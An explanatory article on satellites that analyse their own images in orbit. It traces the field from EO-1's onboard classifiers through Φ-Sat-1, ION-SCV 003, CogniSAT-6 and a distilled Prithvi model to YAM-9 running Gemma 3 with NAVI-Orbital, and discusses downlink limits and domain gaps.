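# YAM-9 and NAVI-Orbital: a satellite that describes its own images in orbit

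## How satellite images usually reach their users, and what YAM-9 did differently

YAM-9 is a small Earth-observation satellite that Loft Orbital built and operates. On 16 April 2026 it ran an artificial-intelligence model on images it had just taken, and the model sorted the scenes into types and described them in English without help from the ground. The software that organised the work, NAVI-Orbital, came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The model was Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, which anyone can download and which is small enough to run on a laptop. Its instructions were ordinary sentences. Two of them were to classify places where the natural environment meets human development and to identify the infrastructure around railway hubs, according to Fernholz (2026) in *A satellite just learned to find things on its own*.

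SpaceX carried YAM-9 to orbit on 28 November 2025, according to Loft Orbital's *YAM-9* (2025), and the demonstration took place the following April. The press took up the story two months later. Fernholz's article ran in TechCrunch on 15 June 2026, and the preprint that describes the system, *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) by Juan Delfa Victoria of JPL and colleagues, appeared in the middle of the same month. The preprint claims a first for only one kind of model, and only as far as its authors know. ScienceAlert followed with an article that quotes the preprint and Fernholz's interviews. On 23 June, Loft Orbital (2026) announced a separate agreement to fly future demonstrations of JPL software under a NASA-funded project called Federated Autonomous Measurement.

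### From request to answer

Most satellite images reach their users through a longer process. Suppose a port authority wants to know how many ships are waiting outside its harbour. It sends a request to a satellite operator, often through an API, which lets one computer program place orders with another. The operator adds the harbour to a satellite's schedule. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, but the planet turns beneath it, so it may be days before the satellite passes over the harbour in daylight. Even then, clouds can spoil the picture.

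The satellite captures an image in a fraction of a second and stores it in memory until a ground station comes within radio range. Each pass lasts several minutes, about ten at most, and the satellite transmits what it can in that time. Engineers use the word "downlink" for both the transmission of data to a ground station and the radio link that carries it. Software on the ground then evens out differences between the sensor's detectors, removes distortions caused by the lens and the satellite's motion, and aligns the pixels with a map. Analysis starts only after these corrections. According to Fernholz, analysts use machine-learning algorithms or their own eyes.

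Engineers call this arrangement a "bent pipe" because the satellite only relays data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions*, attribute its slowness to limited downlink bandwidth and short contact with each ground station.

Computing on board can shorten the delays after an image is taken, but not the wait for the satellite to reach the harbour, which may well be the longest wait when there is only one satellite. Once taken, an image may miss one pass over a ground station because other images are ahead of it in the queue, and then it has to wait for the next. Adding satellites shortens the wait for an image to be taken but lengthens the wait for it to be sent down. Furutanpey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *FOOL* that satellites in a growing constellation compete for the same network, so the downlink becomes the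 bottleneck. Passing images between satellites doesn't fully solve this, because the links between them are also scarce, as Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *SpaceRipple*. Even when the images reach the ground, people don't have time to look at all of them.

The time saved depends on the mission, and the round numbers in circulation tend to come from companies with a commercial interest in them. In a profile of the startup Little Place Labs, the Aerospace Corporation reports the firm's claim that findings that now take hours or days could arrive in minutes. The firm also claims to cut the volume of transmitted data by as much as 98 percent. Its software analyses images on the satellite and sends a compact report to the ground through other satellites. The claimed speed depends on this relay as much as on the analysis, because without it a finished report would have to wait for the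 next ground station.

### How much fits through the downlink

An invented example gives a feel for the quantities. Take a camera that makes images of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels in four bands, which is to say that it measures each point in four ranges of colour, for instance blue, green, red and near-infrared. It records each measurement with 12 bits. One image then comes to

4,000 × 4,000 × 4 × 12 = 768 million bits, or 96 megabytes.

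This image takes about 7.7 seconds to send over a 100-megabit-per-second link, so an eight-minute pass carries about 62 images. Compression would raise that number, and a weak signal near the horizon would lower it.

If the satellite instead sends a description of 500 characters, at eight bits each, the same link carries those 4,000 bits in 0.04 milliseconds. The text is 192,000 times smaller than the picture. Delfa Victoria and colleagues call this "semantic compression", or compression by meaning, but unlike ordinary compression, it doesn't let anyone recover the picture. If the description is wrong, or if someone later has another question about the same harbour, the satellite still has to send down the image, or at least a piece of it.

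Planet's Dove, a real type of small imaging satellite, produces about 10,000 images a day, according to Janveja, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Exploiting answer-invariant redundancies in satellite imagery for efficient VLM inference on edge*, who take the figure from a news report of a rocket launch. Sending that many images of the invented size over the invented link would take more than 21 hours, or 160 passes of eight minutes. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth only about 15 times a day. Planet's own images and radios differ from the invented ones, so this calculation does not describe its operations, but it shows why an operator capturing images at that rate needs some combination of faster radios, more ground stations, smaller files and a way to decide what not to send.

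The invented image is a realistic size. Janveja and colleagues tested their method on two public collections of satellite pictures, the larger of which includes images of up to 8,192 by 8,192 pixels. They also calculate that even an area of two kilometres by two, at 30 centimetres per pixel, needs about 6,700 by 6,700 pixels.

### Networks, labels and prompts

Onboard analysis means extracting information from an image on the satellite that took it, before sending anything to the ground. The software that does this is now usually a neural network, which uses layers of arithmetic to turn the numbers of an image into other numbers. The result depends on the network's weights, of which a small network has thousands and a large one billions. During training, engineers run the network on examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, adjust the weights to reduce the error, and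 repeat this many times. Inference is running the trained network on new input. It takes far less computing power than training a large model, which requires a data centre, and so it can be done on a satellite.

Headlines about a satellite "finding things" don't make clear what kind of output its network gives. Scene classification gives a whole image one label from a list, which might be "harbour" for the port authority's picture. Object detection locates each thing separately, usually with a box around it, so the port authority could count its ships. Segmentation labels every pixel as water, quay or ship, so a program can measure areas. NAVI-Orbital did scene classification and also wrote a description of what was in the scene and how its features related to one another. One part of the software is called a "detector", but in ScienceAlert its makers describe it as analysing, classifying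 and summarising images, and don't mention drawing boxes.

A task-specific model does one recognition job, such as finding clouds. It can be small and fast, but it can't do anything else. This is a problem when a user wants to retask a satellite already in orbit, meaning to change what it looks for. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to update an onboard model, which is to send new images down, have people label them, retrain the model on Earth and send the new weights up. Every step is limited by bandwidth, power or heat. *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026), which covers spacecraft that inspect other spacecraft, calls retraining after launch impractical, along with any update of several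 gigabytes. It assumes that the weights stay frozen for the whole mission.

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are one type, according to NASA's account of Prithvi, a foundation model for satellite imagery that can help map burn scars. Du (2025) says such geospatial models could generalise widely even where training data is scarce, but are too big for most space hardware unless engineers shrink them first.

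Gemma 3 is a different kind of foundation model, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and answers in text. The user's written instruction is called the prompt. Janveja and colleagues divide VLM inference into four stages. First, an encoder turns the image into a series of vision tokens, each a list of numbers that represents part of the picture. A second component then converts these tokens into the form the language model uses for words. Next, the language model processes the converted tokens together with the prompt. Finally, it produces the answer one text token at a time, each a word or part of a word.

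With a prompt, the list of things to look for is no longer part of the model's weights, so an operator can type "railway station" today and "flooded road" tomorrow. Engineers call a model's performance zero-shot when it does a task from a written instruction alone, with no training examples for that task. The model may still have seen pictures of railway stations during training. If its training data was broad, it very probably has, perhaps from above. *Visual Language Models as Operator Agents in the Space Domain* (2025) considers prompting especially powerful where computing resources are tight, because it needs little or no further training. However, *Post-Launch Capability Expansion* found that the phrasing of the prompt materially changed how well a model marked out the parts of a spacecraft. Models that accept any question also answer some of them poorly. *OmniEarth* (2026), a test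 of 19 VLMs on 9,295 Earth-observation images, found them still limited in fine-grained understanding.

### Analysis before the downlink

On YAM-9, the analysis took place just after the exposure instead of at the end of the chain. Gemma 3 also analyzed some images straight from the camera, without the correction step. JPL had not trained the model further on pictures from that camera, which left a domain gap, the difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on.

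NAVI-Orbital also changed how operators retask the satellite. In the passage of the preprint that ScienceAlert quotes, Delfa Victoria and colleagues write that teaching a satellite to recognise a new feature has meant writing command sequences, revalidating the onboard software and uploading new program files. With NAVI-Orbital, an operator edits a prompt and uploads that instead. The operator still has to wait for a radio contact with the satellite, but a sentence is a very small upload, and its author does not need to know how to write spacecraft commands.

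Analyzing images on board reduces transmission but requires more computing. Janveja and colleagues ran a VLM called LLaVA-1.5 on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact Nvidia computer of the same type as the one aboard YAM-9. LLaVA-1.5 accepts images of only 336 by 336 pixels, so they had to split the 6,700 by 6,700 picture into about 400 tiles, each of which became 576 vision tokens. Answering one question about the whole picture took between five and seven minutes. Over the hypothetical link of 100 megabits per second, again with four bands at 12 bits, the same picture would reach the ground in 22 seconds. Sending the image can therefore be quicker than questioning it on board once a ground station is in view. Onboard analysis saves time when no station is in view, or when there are more images than the next pass can carry.

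Shrinking the image before inference avoids most of that computing, and for some questions the lost detail doesn't matter. If two kilometres of coast are shrunk to 336 pixels across, each pixel covers about six metres. That may be detailed enough to tell a harbour from a beach, but it is far too coarse for counting small boats, which are only a few pixels each.

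## 2003 to 2024: satellites that classified their own images with task-specific models

More than twenty years before the YAM-9 demonstration, software aboard NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite distinguished lava, floodwater, ice and cloud in new images. NASA had launched EO-1 in November 2000 to test new cameras. After its planned one-year mission, JPL used it to test the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, a program that analysed images on board and changed the satellite's later observations in response. The developers had intended the program for another mission, Techsat-21, and adapted it to EO-1 after that mission was cancelled. Because Techsat-21 would have carried a radar and EO-1 carried a camera, they had to change both the list of targets and the algorithms that detected them.

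### Earth Observing-1

The program used images from Hyperion, a hyperspectral camera that measured each 30-metre-wide pixel on the ground in 220 narrow bands of the spectrum. Water, ice, vegetation and hot rock each have a different pattern of brightness across the bands, so a program can often tell them apart one pixel at a time, without recognising shapes.

*Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes how the satellite processed its images. After each exposure, the satellite saved the full image to its recorder. The software then read back into memory only a strip of roughly 8 by 30 kilometres, in 12 of the 220 bands, because the processor could not handle more. A detector searched the strip for one phenomenon and produced a score.

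Each detector had its own recipe. The one for volcanoes looked for peaks in the infrared, and the one for clouds compared brightness in six bands with fixed thresholds. For floods, the software used ratios between bands to separate water from land, then compared the count of water pixels with an earlier image of the same river in its dry state. Another classifier sorted pixels into snow, water, ice and land. At Round Lake in Minnesota, the team used its output to calculate

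ice pixels ÷ (ice pixels + water pixels),

which approaches 1 as the lake freezes over and 0 as it thaws.

Scientists put considerable effort into studying Hyperion images and writing the first of these recipes by hand. JPL then tried machine learning. Castano, Mazzoni and colleagues (2006), in *Onboard Classifiers for Science Event Detection on a Remote Sensing Spacecraft*, describe classifiers that pick out high-priority data for the downlink. One was a support vector machine, a method that learns the boundary between two classes from labelled examples. It did slightly better than the scientists' recipe on hand-labelled test scenes, and both had been running on EO-1 for over a year by the time of publication. *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (2022) dates machine learning on spacecraft to EO-1 in 2003. That looks a little early, since the cloud detector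 that EO-1 ran in March 2003 used thresholds, and Chien and colleagues describe the learned classifiers as a more recent addition.

Depending on a detector's score, the software could move an image up the downlink queue, reduce it to a summary or delete it. It could also request another image. If it found fresh lava on Mount Etna, for example, it passed a request to an onboard planner called CASPER. CASPER added the observation to the schedule and checked for conflicts, such as two activities that together needed more power than the satellite had. It then moved, changed or removed activities until no conflict remained, which took tens of minutes. A third program turned the plan into commands and checked each one before sending it on.

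The experiment could use about 4 million instructions per second, while an ordinary desktop computer of the time could run 2,000 to 3,000 million. It ran on the recorder's processor instead of the main one, so that a fault would be less likely to endanger a mission that had cost over $100 million. For the same reason, the team spent weeks or months testing each new build of the software. A build typically needed 100 system-level tests on workstations, and several hundred runs once the team had investigated every anomaly. The first onboard cloud detection came in March 2003, and the first new observation triggered by onboard analysis followed in April 2004. The experiment met its full success criteria that May.

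Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2006), in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, put the gain at more than 100 times as many science events per megabyte of downlink. This ratio rises when a satellite deletes its pictures of quiet volcanoes, even if it records no more eruptions than before. Still, the possible reduction in data was large, because an active volcano typically filled only 5 to 30 pixels of a 256 by 1,024 image. Chien and colleagues calculated that sending only those pixels, in a few key bands, would cut the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

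Sherwood and colleagues also report savings of $1 million a year in operating costs, though these came from automating the schedule, not from recognising anything in the images. Before the new software, scientists waited for a downlink and then often several more days while ground stations shipped the data on tape. If an image showed a forest fire, they asked for another image at the next weekly meeting. By 2006, the satellite had used the software to complete over 400 cycles of analysis and follow-up on its own.

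Sherwood and colleagues wrote that onboard analysis and replanning took minutes. After the software had flown for a decade, Chien, Knight and colleagues (2015) gave the response time as about an hour, by which time EO-1 had travelled most of the way around the Earth. The software could schedule another image of a volcano on a later pass, but it was too slow to change what the camera did on the current one. JPL first tried changing the camera's actions during a pass in 2025, with CogniSAT-6.

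### A cloud filter on Φ-Sat-1

*Learning in Orbit* (2026) recounts that JPL went on to test support vector machines and other classifiers on a small satellite called IPEX in the 2010s. The European Space Agency (ESA) then put a neural network for Earth images into orbit in September 2020 on Φ-Sat-1, a satellite built from six standard units, each a cube about 10 centimetres across. The network had a narrower task than anything EO-1 had done. It only had to identify hyperspectral images that were too cloudy to be worth sending down, since these use as much of the downlink as clear ones.

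The network ran on a Myriad 2, an Intel image-processing chip also used in [a $99 selfie drone], according to eeNews Europe's *First satellite with AI on board uses Intel chip*.

The chip was not made for space, so ESA and the startup Ubotica first had to find out how radiation would affect it. Ubotica's Aubrey Dunne, quoted by Intel, said the radiation-hardened chips normally used in spacecraft can be up to two decades behind commercial ones.

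*CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) describes the original network. It was a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters across a picture to pick up edges, textures and larger patterns. It took an image of 512 by 512 pixels in three bands, covering about 30 by 30 kilometres, and estimated the probability that the image was cloudy, meaning that clouds covered at least 70 percent of it.

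The camera was new, so there were no pictures from it to train on. The team altered 21,546 images from ESA's Sentinel-2 satellites to resemble the new camera's output, then doubled the collection by adding noisy copies. They first trained the network with a threshold of 30 percent, to teach it what clouds look like, and then adjusted its final layers with a threshold of 70 percent.

The two possible mistakes were not equally bad. Sending down a cloudy image wastes some of the downlink, but deleting a clear one loses it for good. The team therefore changed the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, to

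L = −(1/N) × Σ [y log ŷ + 2(1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)],

where N is the number of images, y is 1 for a cloudy image and 0 for a clear one, and ŷ is the network's probability of cloud. The 2 doubles the penalty for mistaking a clear image for a cloudy one. With natural logarithms, a clear image that gets a 90 percent probability of cloud adds 4.6 to the sum, while a cloudy image that gets 10 percent adds only 2.3.

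On a Myriad 2 board on the ground, the network took 325 milliseconds per image and drew 1.8 watts, using about 0.6 joules per image. Its file was 2.1 megabytes, under the 5-megabyte limit that the mission set so operators could upload a replacement. The network classified 92 percent of images correctly. Out of every 1,000 images, it would have discarded 335, including 10 clear ones, and sent down 68 cloudy ones by mistake.

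The accuracy figure is probably too high. The paper's abstract presents it as a test-set result, but according to the results section it comes from all 43,092 images, including 26,834 that the network had trained on. The network correctly classified 16 of 24 scenes that the team picked for their difficulty. It gave a view of the Aral Sea a 99 percent probability of being cloudy, when clouds covered 35 percent of it and much of the rest was ice. It gave fog over Bonneville a probability of 1 percent. A third error, at Lake Erie, matters less because the true cloud cover was 65 percent and the image only just counted as clear.

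Classifying a whole image as cloudy or not also discards the clear part of a mostly cloudy image. Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues suggested segmentation to fix this. The network later became a segmentation model that worked on smaller images of 192 by 192 pixels, according to *Efficient FPGA-accelerated Convolutional Neural Networks for Cloud Detection on CubeSats* (Cratere, Farissi and colleagues, 2025). ESA's *Cloud mask from ɸ-sat-1* (2020) shows a mask of this kind, coloured by the probability of cloud, and reports that the filtering worked in orbit. The 92 percent figure is for the earlier classifier on simulated images, so it doesn't measure how well the satellite did in flight.

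Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni (2021), in *The Φ-Sat-1 mission*, call the mission the first official attempt to run a deep convolutional network on a dedicated accelerator aboard a satellite. This description excludes EO-1's classifiers, which were not deep networks and had no accelerator. Other teams made similar claims with different qualifiers. In March 2021, one group ran a cloud-segmentation network on ESA's experimental satellite OPS-SAT, using a chip with reconfigurable circuits. It processed large images in under 126 milliseconds, which *Embedded cloud segmentation using AI* describes as a first in space, to its authors' knowledge.

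### Retraining a model after launch

Simulated training images are a stopgap until a network can be retrained on pictures from the camera it works with. Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues (2023), in *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery*, did this on ION-SCV 003, or Dauntless David. The Italian company D-Orbit launched this spacecraft in June 2021 to carry small satellites to their orbits. It also carried a computer with a Myriad X, the successor to the Myriad 2, and a simple colour camera that the team compares to a webcam.

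Their software, WorldFloods, labelled each pixel as land, water or cloud, then outlined the water. The outlines took up far less space than the image, and the team hoped to deliver them to rescue workers within minutes. A detailed flood map could otherwise take up to 48 hours.

They first tried it on a preloaded Sentinel-2 image of 10,980 by 10,980 pixels. The software had 2 gigabytes of memory and could run for no more than 10 minutes at a time, so it cut the image into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, saved its progress when time ran out and resumed in the next session. The simplest model took about 15 minutes in orbit. On a flatsat, a copy of a satellite's electronics used for testing on the ground, the same model took 18 minutes and the largest took 41. The file of outlines produced in orbit was almost 4,900 times smaller than the image, but the team had chosen a scene with simple shapes,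 and a factor of about 400 was more typical.

Pictures from the camera on ION-SCV 003 were harder to classify than Sentinel-2 images. Sentinel-2 images are calibrated and have a resolution of 10 metres, while the camera was uncalibrated, had a resolution of about a kilometre, and lacked the infrared bands in which water stands out best. This domain gap was so wide that a model trained on Sentinel-2 images produced mostly random noise. Matching the colours of the two cameras did not help, and neither did training on Sentinel-2 images reduced to the coarser resolution.

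The team then downloaded four of the camera's images, each 2,500 by 1,950 pixels, and marked the areas of land, water and cloud by hand. They cut the images into overlapping tiles, which gave them 5,048 training examples. They trained each model on three of the images and tested it on the fourth. Models that started from the Sentinel-2 weights did no better than models that started from random weights. Both kinds did at least about as well on this camera's images as the original models had done on Sentinel-2 images.

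The choice of model depended partly on the uplink, because the mission limited each upload packet to 500 kilobytes. Before compression, the smallest convolutional network was 540 kilobytes, while the two larger ones were 8.3 and 15 megabytes. The team uploaded new weights for the small network, left the rest of the software unchanged and ran the network in orbit on a picture it had not trained on. Its outlines were good overall, but it marked some false water in one corner where the lens darkened the image. Four labelled pictures are too few to establish how accurate such a model would be over other terrain or in other weather. The team did complete every step of the process, from downloading and labelling images to running new weights in orbit.

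Mateo-Garcia and colleagues call this the first update of a machine-learning payload after deployment. EO-1 had received a new learned classifier years earlier, so the claim is most accurate for a neural network updated only by changing its weights. Other teams trained models in orbit. *Learning in Orbit* credits OPS-SAT with the first retraining of an onboard model on live flight data. Researchers from Oxford University and Trillium Technologies trained a cloud detector in flight on ION-SCV 004, a later D-Orbit carrier, as ESA Φ-lab announced in *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS*.

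Training a model in orbit avoids downlinking the training images, but those images still need labels. In the 2026 flight test on the SpIRIT nanosatellite, Joukhadar and colleagues left the images on board and sent up only approved labels. The update raised the cloud detector's F1 score by 0.871. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed clouds and false alarms, so the detector must have scored below 0.13 before the update, which made it nearly useless on that camera.

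### The cost of a new target

By 2024 ESA was treating onboard models much like phone apps. Φ-Sat-2, launched that August, had separate applications for tasks such as detecting clouds, finding ships and mapping streets. Each ran in memory separate from the flight software, so a crash in one would not affect the satellite. According to eoPortal's *PhiSat-1 & -2 Nanosatellite Mission*, the plan was to improve the applications through the usual cycle of retraining on the ground, then test them in orbit before anyone relied on the results. Simulations suggested that gathering enough images to adjust the ship, cloud and compression applications would take up to two months.

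A new camera could require new labelled images, even for a familiar target such as clouds. *Transfer Learning for Onboard Cloud Segmentation in Thermal Earth Observation* (2025) describes a cloud detector for FOREST-2, a small satellite with a heat-sensing camera. Adding a public collection of Landsat images to the training data raised the detector's average F1 score from 0.850 to 0.877, but the team still needed labelled images from FOREST-2.

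Changing the target took more work. On EO-1, scientists had to study or label images of the new phenomenon, and a new software build then went through weeks or months of tests. Uploading only the weights, as on ION-SCV 003, avoided much of the software testing, but people still had to draw the labels, train the model and check its output. YAM-9's operators could make it look for railway stations by writing a new prompt. For any of these earlier satellites, a team would have had to collect and label pictures of stations, train a model small enough for the onboard computer and the uplink, and validate it before use.

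## 2025 to early 2026: steering the camera and running a foundation model in orbit

In July 2025, JPL used a neural network on board a satellite to aim the camera before the satellite reached the scene. EO-1's software had been too slow for this, but JPL's newer method, Dynamic Targeting, takes less than 90 seconds. The first tests dealt with clouds, which block optical sensors up to two-thirds of the time, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). Φ-Sat-1 could discard cloudy images only after taking them.

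JPL ran the tests on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite that Open Cosmos built and operates. Ubotica supplied its onboard computer, which has a Myriad X chip like the one on ION-SCV 003. The satellite had been in orbit since March 2024. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that it mapped surface water at Valencia and clouds over Ulsan, South Korea, in autumn 2024, but without steering the camera.

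### Looking ahead along the orbit

CogniSAT-6 has only one camera. To see what is coming, the whole satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees, takes a picture, and tilts back to look down. The angle determines how much time it has. A satellite at altitude h that looks ahead at an angle θ from straight down sees a point on the ground at a distance of

d = R × [arcsin((R + h)/R × sin θ) − θ],

where R is the Earth's radius and the angles are in radians. At an altitude of 500 kilometres and an angle of 45 degrees, d is about 522 kilometres. The spot directly beneath the satellite moves along the ground at about 7.1 kilometres per second, so the satellite passes over the point 74 seconds later. This matches the figure that Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) give in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*. An angle of 40 degrees allows about 60 seconds, and 50 degrees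 allows 90.

In that time, the first picture has to get from the camera to the processor. This normally takes minutes on CogniSAT-6 because the camera wasn't designed for this use. The team shortened the transfer by reading out only some of the pixels, in a single band. Turning the satellite back is also slow, so it starts turning before the analysis is finished.

*Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the analysis. A convolutional network marks the cloudy pixels. The software averages them along the direction of travel to get a row of numbers showing how cloudy each position is from left to right. It then slides a window of fixed width along the row and picks the place with the lowest total. If the row were 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and the window covered two positions, it would pick the third and fourth, which add up to 0.3. The software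 then looks up the sideways tilt for that window in a table that the team calculated on the ground. All these steps have to finish within six seconds, before the satellite takes the picture.

Two problems turned up in flight. The camera reads out its colour bands one after another, and at a 50-degree tilt the bands no longer lined up. The first cloud classifiers had relied on several bands, so the team switched to one that needs only a single band. The other problem was the Earth's rotation. The ground at the equator moves east at about 465 metres per second, which over 90 seconds comes to

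465 × 90 = 41,850 metres.

A satellite flying south would therefore find the clear patch up to 42 kilometres from where it had seen it. The team calculated a correction for each pass in advance and built it into the table of tilts.

The team ran the first flight test in mid-July and had run eight by 29 August. On a pass over the Democratic Republic of Congo, the satellite took 60 to 70 seconds to turn back to point downward. That suggests a 45-degree lookahead would be enough. A smaller angle distorts the picture less and leaves less time for the clouds to change.

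JPL described cloud avoidance as proven after the first test. The flights proved that the satellite could complete every step in time, but neither JPL's announcement nor the team's slides include a figure for how many more clear pictures it took as a result. Measuring the gain would require comparing, over many passes, the strip the software chose with the one the camera would otherwise have photographed.

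JPL also called this the first time an Earth-observing satellite had looked ahead, analysed the view with onboard AI and worked out where to point an instrument. The claim depends on the words "onboard AI", because the Japanese satellite GOSAT-2 was already routinely using a separate visible-light sensor to look ahead and steer its main instrument around clouds, as Chien and colleagues acknowledge. CogniSAT-6 had no second sensor, so it had to look ahead with its only camera, then swing it back towards the ground before reaching the scene.

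### Following a moving target

Dynamic Targeting makes one decision per pass, but in January 2026 a team from Caltech and the Aerospace Corporation had a small satellite correct its aim twice a second to keep its heat-sensing camera on the Moon. *Learning in Orbit* describes how the team trained the network for this in orbit, on the satellite's Nvidia Jetson TX2 NX. People on the ground outlined the Moon in 40 of the camera's images and sent up the outlines. In August 2025 the satellite trained the network on the labelled images, going through them 60 times in about 13 minutes. The network's outlines then reached a mean intersection over union (IoU) above 0.9. IoU is the area where a predicted outline and the true one overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

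Keeping the Moon in the middle of the picture was harder than finding it. In the early runs, the satellite kept swinging past the Moon. The team had accidentally set the control software to double every correction, so when the Moon was 10 pixels to the left, the satellite turned as if it were 20 pixels away. The camera also held four frames in a queue, so the software was reacting to old pictures. The team cut the queue to one frame for a run on 9 January, but the average error was still 580 pixels in a picture 640 pixels wide. They then doubled the frame rate and reduced the correction in two steps, from double the measured error to half of it. In the last two runs, the error averaged 7.4 and 13.5 pixels over the first three minutes.

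The Moon network started from weights that the team had trained before launch to imitate DINO, a large foundation model for images. In this technique, called distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a large "teacher", usually trained on far more data than the student's own task could supply. DINO stayed on the ground, and the network that flew could do only one job.

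### How Prithvi went from 1.2 gigabytes to 73 megabytes

A team in Australia and Europe used distillation more ambitiously, to make a foundation model small enough to run on a satellite but still useful for many tasks. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) started from Prithvi, which NASA and IBM had trained on 13 years of Landsat and Sentinel-2 images. They chose a version with 303 million weights, which take up 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes each.

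Prithvi cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and represents each patch by a list of 1,024 numbers. The team reduced the list to 256 numbers and left the rest of the design alone. Most of a model's weights are in tables that turn one such list into another, so shortening the list shrinks the tables in both directions:

(256 ÷ 1,024)² = 1/16.

The smaller model has 19 million weights and takes up 73 megabytes. A model cut down like this has to learn its weights again, so the team trained it as a student, with the original Prithvi as its teacher. The teacher received a complete image and produced a reconstruction. The student received the same image with three-quarters of the patches hidden at random and had to predict the teacher's version of the 147 hidden patches. The team measured the error as the average squared difference over those patches and adjusted only the student's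 weights. To fill in a missing piece of river or forest, a network has to learn how rivers and forests usually continue, and this general knowledge makes it useful for other tasks. After training, the team discarded the part that redraws images and kept the encoder, which turns images into numbers.

The encoder alone doesn't answer any question. For each task, the team attached a small network called a head and trained it on labelled examples, while the encoder's weights stayed fixed. They tried five tasks on public data:

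- deciding whether a whole tile was cloudy;
- marking each cloudy pixel;
- mapping floodwater, with 446 scenes from 11 floods;
- finding landslides, with 4,884 images of mountain regions;
- estimating the weight of forest vegetation per hectare, with 11,463 scenes from Finland.

The small model came within one percentage point of the original on both cloud tasks. Its error on forest vegetation was within 3 percent of the original's, and its results for floods and landslides were similarly close. The team ran these tests on the ground, using images from well-calibrated satellites, and took only the cloud and flood tasks beyond this stage.

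### What ran in orbit

The model ran in orbit on IMAGIN-e, an experimental computer and camera system on the outside of the International Space Station. IMAGIN-e has 16 ordinary processor cores and no AI accelerator. A power fault had disabled its main camera, so the team uploaded test scenes with the model and used the model to look for clouds and floods in them.

The first runs ended early because the model worked the processor so hard that the computer approached its temperature limit and shut itself down. This had never happened with the copy in the laboratory. The team reduced the number of active cores, and after that every run finished, with the same scores as on the ground. The experiment showed that a compact foundation model runs correctly in orbit if the computer doesn't overheat, but the model never processed an image taken in orbit by the station's own camera.

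The team had also planned to use Kanyini, a South Australian satellite launched in August 2024. A fault in mid-2025 cut off its imaging payload, so they tested the foundation model on the payload's engineering model, a working equivalent on the ground. One Kanyini image makes 88 tiles. The foundation model took 5.35 seconds to classify each tile for clouds, and the whole run took just over nine minutes. The cloud filter designed for Φ-Sat-1 had needed a third of a second on the same type of chip, for an image with five times as many pixels as one tile. The foundation model therefore took more than 80 times as long per pixel to do a very similar job. An operator who only wants to find clouds would do better with the older kind of network.

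NASA announced in May 2026 that the researchers had uploaded the compressed Prithvi model to both Kanyini and IMAGIN-e and tested it on "two in-orbit platforms". Du and colleagues, however, write that they could not test it on Kanyini in orbit. SmartSat CRC, the research centre that led the Kanyini mission, reports that the team lost contact with the satellite's camera in July 2025. The preprint is the better evidence because it comes from the people who did the work and explains in detail which hardware they used. Prithvi did reach orbit, but only on IMAGIN-e. NASA's writer may have mistaken the tests on Kanyini's ground hardware for tests on the satellite.

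### The domain gap in numbers

Kanyini took more than 50 images before its payload failed, according to *Kanyini Mission*, a page from the South Australian government's space office (SASIC). Du and colleagues used 40 of them to test a foundation model on images from an unfamiliar camera. They had trained the cloud heads on Sentinel-2 images, in which a pixel covers 10 to 20 metres. A Kanyini pixel covers 75 metres, so a small cloud and the field beside it can share a pixel. The two cameras also record different brightness values for the same surface.

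To score the model, the team needed correct answers for the new images. They produced most of these automatically and then checked and corrected them by hand. For water they used an index that compares the light a surface reflects in green (G) and near-infrared (N):

(G − N) ÷ (G + N).

Water absorbs near-infrared light, so it gets a high value, while plants reflect it strongly and get a low one.

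The cloud classifier's accuracy fell by 48.2 percentage points to 39.77 percent, below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. The model that marked individual cloudy pixels did just as badly, with a mean IoU of 37 percent. The same domain gap had caused the flood maps on ION-SCV 003 to fail, and pretraining on years of satellite images had not closed it.

Flood mapping, however, improved slightly. Its mean IoU rose by 3.4 percentage points to 82.4 percent, and the IoU for water alone rose by 8.5 points. Du and colleagues suggest that Kanyini's camera may resemble the pretraining data more closely in this case, but that is hard to reconcile with the cloud results, which came from the same camera. The Kanyini scenes may instead have been easier. The comparison changed the locations and the labelling method as well as the camera, so some of the difference in either task may have other causes.

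The team then retrained the heads on Kanyini images and left the encoder unchanged. Cloud-classification accuracy rose to 97.22 percent, and the IoU reached 90 percent for marking clouds and 91 percent for marking floods. Du and colleagues also tried using only half or a quarter of the labelled images. The pretrained encoder's advantage over a network trained from scratch was largest when labels were scarce, as they usually are on a new mission. With all the flood labels available, though, the encoder with a new head did worse than the network trained from scratch, and only a head that had first learned from Sentinel-2 images made up the difference.

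The encoder was never retrained, so it had evidently kept the information needed to recognise clouds in Kanyini's images, and the old head was misclassifying it. This is encouraging for missions that can collect a few labelled images after launch. JPL ran Gemma 3 on YAM-9 without retraining any part of it on such images, so a good score on other satellites' images would be weak evidence of how well it performs on YAM-9's own.

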